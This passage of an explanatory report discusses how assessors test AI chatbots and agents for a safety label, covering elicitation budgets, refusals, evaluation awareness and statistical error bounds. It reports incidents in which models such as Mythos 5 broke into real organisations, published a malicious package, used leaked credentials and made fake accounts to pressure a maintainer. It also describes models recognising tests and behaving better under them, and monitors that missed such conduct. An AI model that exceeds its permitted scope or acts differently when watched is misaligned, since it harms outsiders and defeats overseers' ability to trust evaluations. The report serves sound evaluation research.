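In the same study, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, although the software stopped the model if it kept repeating itself. Allowing more than one answer raised average success by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain came within three submissions on FrontierMath but took twelve or thirteen on Humanity's Last Exam. A limit of three attempts per task would therefore miss much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

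Testers can also divide the same total number of tokens among several independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs produced at least one correct answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. A report that gives only the total number of tokens omits how the testers divided them.

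Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. Resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Whether a test should include feedback depends on what the attacker would know. A pupil who tries to enter a records system can see whether the attempt worked, so a break-in test should include feedback. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for a chemical process may not learn of an error until much later, so a test with instant feedback would exaggerate the danger. Scoring raises a similar problem. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even when nobody had told the model which one was correct. When they counted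 only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

### Refusals and further training

A chatbot that refuses to attack the practice server scores zero, and so does one that tries and fails. If a pupil later finds wording that gets past the refusal, a zero that came from refusing is no longer of any use to the school. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and by switching off the filters that check prompts and answers.

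If the label will make a claim about the model's capability, testers need to remove its refusals first. They need to leave the refusals in place, and have skilled people try to get past them, if the label will claim that the chatbot resists misuse. The scheme owner should publish both results because they measure different things. The International Network asks assessors to record which safeguards were on and any methods they used to defeat them. It also recommends reading failed runs, because a model may refuse so subtly that an automatic grader marks the refusal as an ordinary wrong answer.

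Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples such as worked solutions to other break-ins. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can bring out harmful behaviour that prompting alone doesn't, and so gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of what the model can do. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues don't measure how much fine-tuning or removing refusals adds, so their effects are harder to judge than those of the scaffold or the token budget.

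### Trying hard without fooling oneself

Elicitation requires trial and error, but if testers try a hundred prompts on the same fifty tasks and report the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups: two to five tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final result. Testers should not look at the final group until they have finished tuning.

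A thorough test therefore needs many tasks. If a quarter of the tasks go into the final group, the assessor needs about 200 tasks to report a result on 50. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an assessor with thousands of tasks could use a smaller share for tuning.

Separating tuning from the final runs keeps tuning from biasing the estimate of how often the model succeeds. A success during tuning still shows what the model can do. If the model breaks into a practice server while the testers are still adjusting prompts, the assessor should report that success even if every final run fails.

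The AI Security Institute has turned its practice into a checklist. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for gross failures, such as a model that isn't using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might improve the result. They also share negative results with colleagues so other teams don't repeat the work. The institute admits that parts of elicitation remain a craft, which is one reason a checklist alone can't show that the testers tried hard enough.

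### When the testers' failure limits what users can do

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling." Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, takes the same position and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a danger threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

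This is a careful way to report an inconclusive test, but it doesn't help a scheme owner decide whether to award a label. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of such tests is to establish an upper bound, not a lower one.

The best reply, which Barnett and Thiergart allow for misuse, is that testers only need to get more out of the model than its users will. At the school, the testers could be better hackers than any pupil and have ten times as many tokens, a custom scaffold and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If they fail on tasks no harder than the real break-in, the pupils will probably fail too. With this bounding argument, an assessor can check a comparison between two groups of people instead of having to work out everything the model could ever do.

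The testers have to be compared with all the pupils together, because one pupil who succeeds can share the method with the rest. The pupils will also make far more attempts than the testers can, so the testers' attempts need to be much better.

Testers can also build in a safety margin by using tasks easier than the one they fear. If the model can't exploit a well-known flaw in a small program, even with generous help, it is unlikely to find unknown flaws in a well-defended network. This may be why OpenAI calls elicitation a lower bound but says in its newer framework that some tests can help rule out dangerous capability levels. The inference holds only if the easier task is a necessary step toward the harder one, or at least a good sign of the skills it requires.

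The argument works best when the company keeps the model on its own servers, the tools stay the same and the scheme owner knows who the users are. The homework company can limit how many tokens each pupil uses, watch for attacks and prevent pupils from training the model. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the old result may expire, but the assessor can repeat the test with the new scaffold, and the company can restrict the chatbot if the new result is bad.

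As Barnett and Thiergart note, testers lose most of their advantage once a developer releases the weights. They would have to outdo every skilled person who downloads the model, including people using methods not yet invented. Fine-tuning the model before release, as OpenAI proposes, covers some of today's methods but not later ones, and the developer can't recall the copies when a better method appears. A scheme owner could still label an open-weight model with a dated record of what testers tried, but should not present that record as a clearance for all users.

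The bounding argument also covers only what people can get out of a model. It doesn't cover a model that performs worse because it has noticed it is being tested, and even the most skilled testers might not be able to correct for that.

### What assessors need to see

Testers can outdo users only if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels of access.

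At Access Level 1, assessors can send prompts and read the model's answers and reasoning. They also get a helpful-only version of the model, the option to switch off filters, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a list of its safeguards. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses its words, the probabilities it assigns to them, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. Level 3 lets assessors inspect and alter the calculations inside the model and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third.

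Practice was well short of this when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, both outside assessors, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. They argue that assessors with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. They knew of no outside assessor who had tried Level 3 methods on a closed model, but considered Level 2 within reach for leading companies. With deeper access, a careless or malicious assessor could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

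How much access and time an assessor needs depends on what customers can do. An assessor with a week, an ordinary account and the model's refusals switched on is in much the same position as a skilled customer. If that assessor fails to draw out a dangerous capability, the failure is little evidence that a customer who keeps trying for a month would fail too. If customers can fine-tune the model and the assessor can't, the assessor's results can't set an upper limit on what customers could get the model to do.

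Only the laboratory that made the homework chatbot's model can provide all of this access, because the seller just rents the model. If the laboratory refuses, the assessor can still test the chatbot as sold, but the label should not suggest that anyone measured the model's full capability. When testing takes a long time, the developer may change the model before release, so the assessor should check that the version on sale is the one tested.

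### What should accompany "not found"

Published research often leaves out details that readers need. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

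The median paper tested models well behind the best one at the time. On a capability index, the gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model on the index, so its true size is uncertain. A scheme owner should not treat a paper's claim that "AI cannot do this" as evidence about a product on sale today, though Gringras and Salahshoor stress that an old model doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong.

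Suppose an assessor now tests the model behind the homework chatbot on 50 practice break-ins, with one run at each and up to 1 million tokens per run, and the model succeeds at none. When the assessor repeats the test with up to 10 million tokens per run, it succeeds at six. The first test supports the statement "The model succeeded at none of 50 practice break-ins, with one run at each and up to 1 million tokens per run." The second supports the statement "With up to 10 million tokens per run, the model succeeded at 6 of the same 50 break-ins."

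The statement about the smaller test remains true after the larger one, but printing it alone would now mislead people. Neither result supports the claim that the model "cannot break into computer systems", and the larger one shows that the claim is false for at least some practice systems. We also can't infer from six successes out of 50 what would happen with 100 million tokens. If the model had succeeded at four tasks with 5 million tokens, its score would have risen from 8% to 12% over the last doubling. By McFadyen and colleagues' formula, that is about 13 points for each tenfold increase, far above their one-point threshold for a plateau. With so few successes the estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to think the model has reached its limit.

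If the homework company stops each pupil's account at 1 million tokens, that could support a narrower claim about the chatbot, provided the limit works. But a pupil could ask for a summary of the work so far and paste it into a friend's account. McFadyen and colleagues used summaries in much the same way to continue their runs past the model's reading limit. The assessor would need to test whether several accounts together can do what one account can't.

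If the assessor had stopped at 1 million tokens, they should have reported at least the information in this table along with the result "not found". The entries are invented.

| What to disclose | Entry for the smaller test |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | March version of the model, 1 to 26 June 2026 |
| Assumed attacker | A pupil with one ordinary account and no training in hacking |
| Tasks | 50 practice break-ins, kept separate from 150 used for exploration and tuning |
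| Scaffold and tools | Two scaffolds tried during tuning, and the better one used; command line but no internet |
| Token budget and reasoning | 1 million per run at the highest reasoning setting; nothing larger tried |
| Attempts and scoring | One run per task, unlimited submissions, success if any submission worked |
| Feedback | The server showed when a break-in had worked |
| Refusals and filters | Both off |
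| Further training | None, because the developer did not allow it |
| Testers and access | Two security specialists for 20 working days at Access Level 1; 60 prompts tried |
| Successes during tuning | None |
| How the failed runs ended | 31 ran out of tokens and 19 kept repeating the same approach |

The reader would have seen from the last row that a larger budget might change the result. A run that uses up its tokens may have been close to succeeding, whereas one that keeps repeating itself has probably stopped making progress. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, but no HealthBench runs did. When 31 of 50 failed runs ran out of tokens, the assessor should try a larger budget before reporting "not found".

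## Testing behaviour that changes with the setting or with signs of a test

Skilled testers with a generous budget can learn a lot about what the homework chatbot is able to do. A school also wants to know what it tends to do when nobody is pushing it, and those tendencies can change with details that don't affect its abilities. Anthropic measured such a change in 2026 by replaying a hacking exercise in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 had strayed from the practice network and attacked a real company. The model acted against the company's website again in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on one of the company's systems saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and with an explicit note from the operator it was zero.

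All four figures describe the same model, so no single one is the rate at which Opus 4.7 attacks outsiders. A propensity result has to state the configuration and instructions, what happened earlier in the session, and what the model could read about the people affected. For the chatbot, an honest result might be "In 500 simulated English conversations with a pupil who wanted help with an essay, it wrote the whole essay in 12," which doesn't cover a pupil who has been pleading for an hour.

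A test is one of the settings that can change a model's behaviour. Makers have tuned cars and appliances to do well in the laboratory, but a model may behave differently under test even if nobody planned it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in a fifth of its conversations with distressed pupils. If it behaves the same way under test, its chance of giving none in 30 test conversations is about 1 in 800. If it instead recognises nine tests in ten and gives no harmful advice in those, its rate under test falls to 2% and its chance of a clean result rises to about 55%. Thirty clean conversations therefore practically rule out a chatbot this harmful if it behaves the same under test, but are only weak evidence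 against one that recognises most tests. Running more conversations helps only if the chatbot fails to recognise some of them as tests.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can mention a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers need different experiments to measure recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour. Three studies from 2026 show how loosely these are connected.

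*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The team collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Some questions were direct and others indirect, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, with informal phrasing and reactive follow-ups. Because a question that works well on one model can fail on another, the team used a fifth of the records to pick the best set of up to five questions for each model.

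Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest, so models released since may well do better.

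These scores depend on which models produced the records. Every model tended to rate sessions produced by Claude models as more like real use, and differences between the source models explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a model would consider the question without being asked, or do anything differently as a result.

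It is easier to count how often a model remarks on being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a low rate does not show that a model can't tell tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights, which let them examine the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. In each model they found an internal pattern that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then had each model answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times and used another model to look for signs of awareness in the answers. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

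The internal pattern also barely predicted which prompts would lead to a remark. The correlation stayed below 0.19, where 1 is perfect, and for most of the models a random pattern predicted remarks about as well. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the pattern may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions. Even so, an assessor who finds no remarks can't conclude that the model detected no signs of a test.

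A model's behaviour also varies with the kind of test awareness it shows. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran each of 55 harmful requests 500 times on the open model Qwen3-32B and sorted the results by what the model wrote in its reasoning.

| What the model wrote about a test | Share of responses | Refused the request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user may be testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
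| The user may be testing its limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no purpose given | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Zhuang and Aranguri chose these requests because they produced the most remarks, so the shares don't show how often the model suspects a test in general. Remarks and refusals are only correlated, and a more blatant request might cause both. The gap remains when every request counts equally, with refusal rates of 39%, 49% and 74% for the first three rows. Zhuang and Aranguri also found that inserting such remarks into the model's reasoning changed how often it complied, but they describe the direction of the change inconsistently.

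If this pattern holds for other models, an assessor can't tell how far to trust a result from a single rate of test awareness. A chatbot may look much safer than it is if it often suspects that its limits are being tested, but only slightly safer if it suspects a test of its essay-writing. Awareness can also make a model look less safe, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may treat attacking its surroundings as harmless.

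### When an assessor declines to give a verdict

Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic publication, describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model so often remarked on being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar on a smaller scale in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They still reported its behaviour in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, along with a measure of that awareness. An assessor can therefore decline to draw a conclusion from one set of tests and still publish its findings from another.

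Every scheme should let its assessors return "no finding", with full payment and a published reason. An assessor who can only pass or fail a product will be tempted to pass one whose test results were clean but unreliable, especially if the developer is paying. If the scheme awards a seal, a product with "no finding" must not receive one. The developer should also have to disclose that result to any other assessor it approaches, or it could keep looking until it found a less careful one.

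The scheme owner would need to say in advance how much test awareness is too much, and any figure will be a judgement call. A limit based only on a model's remarks about being tested would favour models that recognise tests without saying so. It would be better to also ask the model directly, as Li and colleagues do, and to check whether its behaviour differs between the tests it remarks on and the rest.

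### Incidents that pre-release tests did not predict

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. These tests check whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required finding a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant there was. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models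 believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. A search of about 481 million transcripts had confirmed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and closer study of the first three had changed the company's view of the models' reasoning. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

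The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

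Anthropic then replayed the run with altered evidence. When it added signs that the target was real at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the practice network in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

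The model's behaviour also depended on when it was reminded of the exercise's limits. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier, and in none without a reminder. A short test that begins with clear rules could therefore give a much better result than a long job in which the model read the rules many steps earlier.

Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. The favourable comparison with Opus 4.8 may have been accurate for the settings Anthropic had tried. Anthropic has since added an exercise of this kind, which will help it test later models in this situation but not in situations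 nobody has thought of.

### Two readings of the replay evidence

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an incident in July when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, that UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what code the project accepts.

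Anthropic and UK AISI each replayed the incident with Mythos 5 and newer models, and published separate analyses on 23 October. UK AISI's researchers edited the summary the model had kept of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then simulated the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

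The table sets these replays beside the simulation that Anthropic had built in September from its own incidents.

| Experiment | Mythos 5 | Newer Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs | About 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, October, as reported by Brinsa | Began the attack in 83% of replays | 0% to 13% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, October | Attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked frequently; no attacks by Opus 5.5 to analyse |

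Both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic doubts that awareness explains the difference. It has some evidence for the alternative, having reported in September that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of the models it compared. But UK AISI noticed in the transcripts that Opus 5.5 wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment. Models that write this generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement.

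Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments. UK AISI and Anthropic each ran their own replays, and two fairly new models that attacked frequently in UK AISI's may not have done so in Anthropic's. Anthropic can also examine how it trained its models, while Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave one question about training open because answering it would require detailed information about the process. Anthropic also sells the newer models, which gives it an interest in the more favourable explanation.

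Opus 5.5 may have become both less willing to attack and better at spotting tests, and a comparison with older models can't separate these changes if they happened together. A scheme owner should be as cautious as UK AISI, because a clearance needs evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A scheme owner also can't assume that newer models behave better, because UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

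When a test shows bad behaviour, the developer might object that its model attacked only because it had detected that the victims were simulated. Before doing harm in Anthropic's September simulation, the newer models always wrote that the victims were simulated. This was true, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. But Mythos 5 had written much the same thing while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

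### What an assessor can do

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models in one specific job, as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. For the homework chatbot, an assessor could start from real conversations that pupils have agreed to share, including the spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and use the seller's actual instructions and filters. The assessor could then use Li and colleagues' method to check whether models can still tell these tests from real conversations.

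Making tests of agents more realistic can also make them riskier. Live internet access made UK AISI's challenge more realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach a real maintainer. UK AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Its later experiments used simulators, which a capable model may recognise as simulated. An assessor can make a simulation more convincing but can't show that the next model won't recognise it.

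Testing in several settings catches some problems that a single realistic test misses. The incidents suggest which details to vary: how long the job has run, how recently the model read the rules, whether the task is possible within them, and whether anything shows that outsiders are involved. For the chatbot, the assessor might vary the pupil's age, language and mood, and whether the request comes in the first message or the fiftieth. An average over these settings would hide the bad results, so the assessor should publish the worst result beside it. The list of settings will still have gaps, just as Anthropic's extensive testing of its models missed the combination that mattered.

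Evidence from actual use avoids part of this problem, because real pupils use the chatbot in settings that no tester invented. The seller could pilot the chatbot in a few schools and, with the families' consent, let the assessor read a sample of conversations. But a small pilot will miss rare failures, and a large one exposes many pupils to a product nobody has cleared. Automated monitoring can cover more conversations, but it can also miss failures. Anthropic found that new monitors which read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

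None of these methods helps an assessor whom the developer excludes from pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that this happened to UK AISI.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores beside the results of safety tests. The report should state how well the model recognises the tests when asked, how often it remarks on them unasked, and what kind of test it suspects. It should also give separate results for runs with and without such remarks. This requires access to the model's reasoning, which an ordinary user account may not show. Even a developer with full access can underestimate the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

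Suppose an assessor runs 400 simulated conversations with distressed pupils, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in seven, or 1.75%. In 120 of the conversations, the chatbot's reasoning mentions a possible test. All seven failures are among the other 280, a rate of 2.5%. The assessor should publish both figures, but 2.5% is not a corrected estimate of the rate in schools. The chatbot may have recognised some of the 280 conversations as tests without mentioning it, in which case the true rate could be higher. It may also have mentioned a test mostly in conversations where it would have behaved well anyway, in which case awareness doesn't explain the difference between the two figures.

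## Turning test results into a figure with an error bound

An assessor who runs 300 test conversations and finds no harmful answers can publish an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence level, but not a failure rate of zero. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of a clean result, so the test is good evidence against a rate above 1%.

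### The bound for a clean test

Suppose a chatbot breaks the test's standard in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the testers choose *n* conversations independently. The chance that it passes any one conversation is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model passes all *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, would be less than 5%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

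If a test finds violations, the numerator rises to about 4.7 for one violation, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One violation in 2,000 prompts therefore gives an observed rate of 0.05% and an upper bound of about 0.24%.

### One clean test and five bounds

Suppose an assessor sends a chatbot 24,000 prompts, 2,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, and an automated judge flags no violations. The right bound depends on what the label will claim.

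| Claim | Calculation | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The violation rate over all the prompts | 3 / 24,000 | 0.0125% |
| The rate in one category, chosen before the test | 3 / 2,000 | 0.15% |
| The rate in every one of the 12 categories | 5.48 / 2,000 | 0.27% |
| The rate in one category, if the judge catches 80% of violations | 0.15% / 0.8 | 0.19% |
| The rate in every category, with the same judge | 0.27% / 0.8 | 0.34% |

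The first two rows are consistent. If all the violations came from self-harm prompts, which make up a twelfth of the total, an overall rate of 0.0125% would mean a rate of 0.15% for self-harm. A parent who is concerned about self-harm needs the self-harm rate.

The third row is higher because the assessor is making 12 claims at once. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the 12 is too low can reach 46%. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the assessor allows each category a twelfth of that, about 0.42%, which changes the 3 in the formula to 5.48.

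The last two rows allow for a judge that misses violations. If it catches 80% of them, a true rate of 0.19% produces a flagged rate of 0.15%. The assessor also has to measure the catch rate. If the judge caught 80 of 100 violations labelled by people, its true catch rate could be as low as about 72%, which raises the bound for one category to 0.21%. That figure depends on two 95% bounds both holding, so the assessor can guarantee only 90% confidence in it.

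Checking a few answers by hand doesn't solve this. If people read 500 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find no violations, they have shown only that fewer than about 0.6% of passed answers contain one, and that limit is far above the rates in the table. The assessor learns more by giving the judge a large set of known violations, including subtle ones, and counting how many it catches.

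### A grade threshold of 0.1%

The overall bound of 0.0125% is well below 0.1%, the limit for AILuminate's top grade. If a scheme applied the same limit to each category, even a perfect score on 2,000 prompts couldn't show that a category met it. Ghosh and colleagues grade each hazard as well as the whole, and with AILuminate's 1,000 hidden prompts per hazard, a perfect score supports a bound of only about 0.3%.

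To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate in one category is below 0.1%, the assessor needs 2,995 prompts without a violation. Showing this for all 12 categories together takes about 5,480 prompts per category. If the judge catches 80% of violations, it takes about 6,850 per category, or roughly 82,000 in total.

A scheme based only on the observed rate would be much more lenient. Two violations in 2,000 prompts give an observed rate of 0.1%, which equals the limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is 0.31%. A rule that allows no violations is too strict, because a chatbot with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would still fail a test of 2,995 prompts about 45% of the time. A larger test that allows a few violations would be fairer to good products. A scheme owner who can't pay for one should set a looser limit for single categories or publish only the overall grade.

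### From a percentage to a day's use

Even a rate of 0.0125% would mean 1,250 violations a day in a service that handles 10 million daily conversations similar to the test prompts. The true number could be zero, since 0.0125% is only an upper bound. If the test had found a single violation, the bound would have risen to about 2,000 a day.

The conversion works only for conversations like those in the test. Suppose the testers wrote every prompt to provoke a bad answer, and 1% of the service's conversations resemble those prompts. The bound then covers 100,000 conversations a day and allows about 12 violations among them. The other 9.9 million are probably safer, but the test doesn't measure their violation rate.

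### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the testers chose their prompts independently, but test writers often reword one scenario many times. If the 24,000 prompts came from 1,000 scenarios with 24 wordings each, and the wordings of each scenario always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 1,000 independent trials and the bound would be 0.3%, 24 times higher.

Real wordings are usually somewhere in between. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 24 wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the 24,000 prompts count as about 7,300, and the bound is 0.04%. The assessor can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same, and has to take it from tests of other chatbots or, more cautiously, count scenarios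 instead of prompts.

A model's answers also vary randomly between runs, so testing one answer per request can miss harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

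Some of this increase could come from the automated judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as producing harm even if every answer were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that, though its error rate may vary by model.

The bound still holds for the average rate if the testers use the same randomness settings as the product and draw one answer for each prompt. But a test with no failures doesn't show that any particular prompt is safe, because a pupil who asks again may get a different answer. An assessor also can't ask 2,400 prompts ten times each and count them as 24,000 prompts.

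If the test prompts differ from real use, the bound can be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the test results alone. Suppose the test consists entirely of short English questions, on which the chatbot never fails, but it fails in 1% of long late-night conversations. If such conversations make up 2% of 10 million a day, the chatbot commits 2,000 violations a day, well above the supposed maximum of 1,250.

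The formula also assumes that users encounter failures at random, but some users look for them. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. Someone who keeps trying new wordings will find the harmful ones much faster than random sampling would. A red team also searches for failures rather than sampling at random, so an assessor can't turn its results into a failure rate.

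Raising the number of clean prompts from 24,000 to 240,000 lowers the overall bound from 0.0125% to 0.00125% but does not change the elicitation gap. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a reasoning benchmark with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence an observer can gain from watching software run without failing. If the observer starts with no belief about its reliability and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance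 that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

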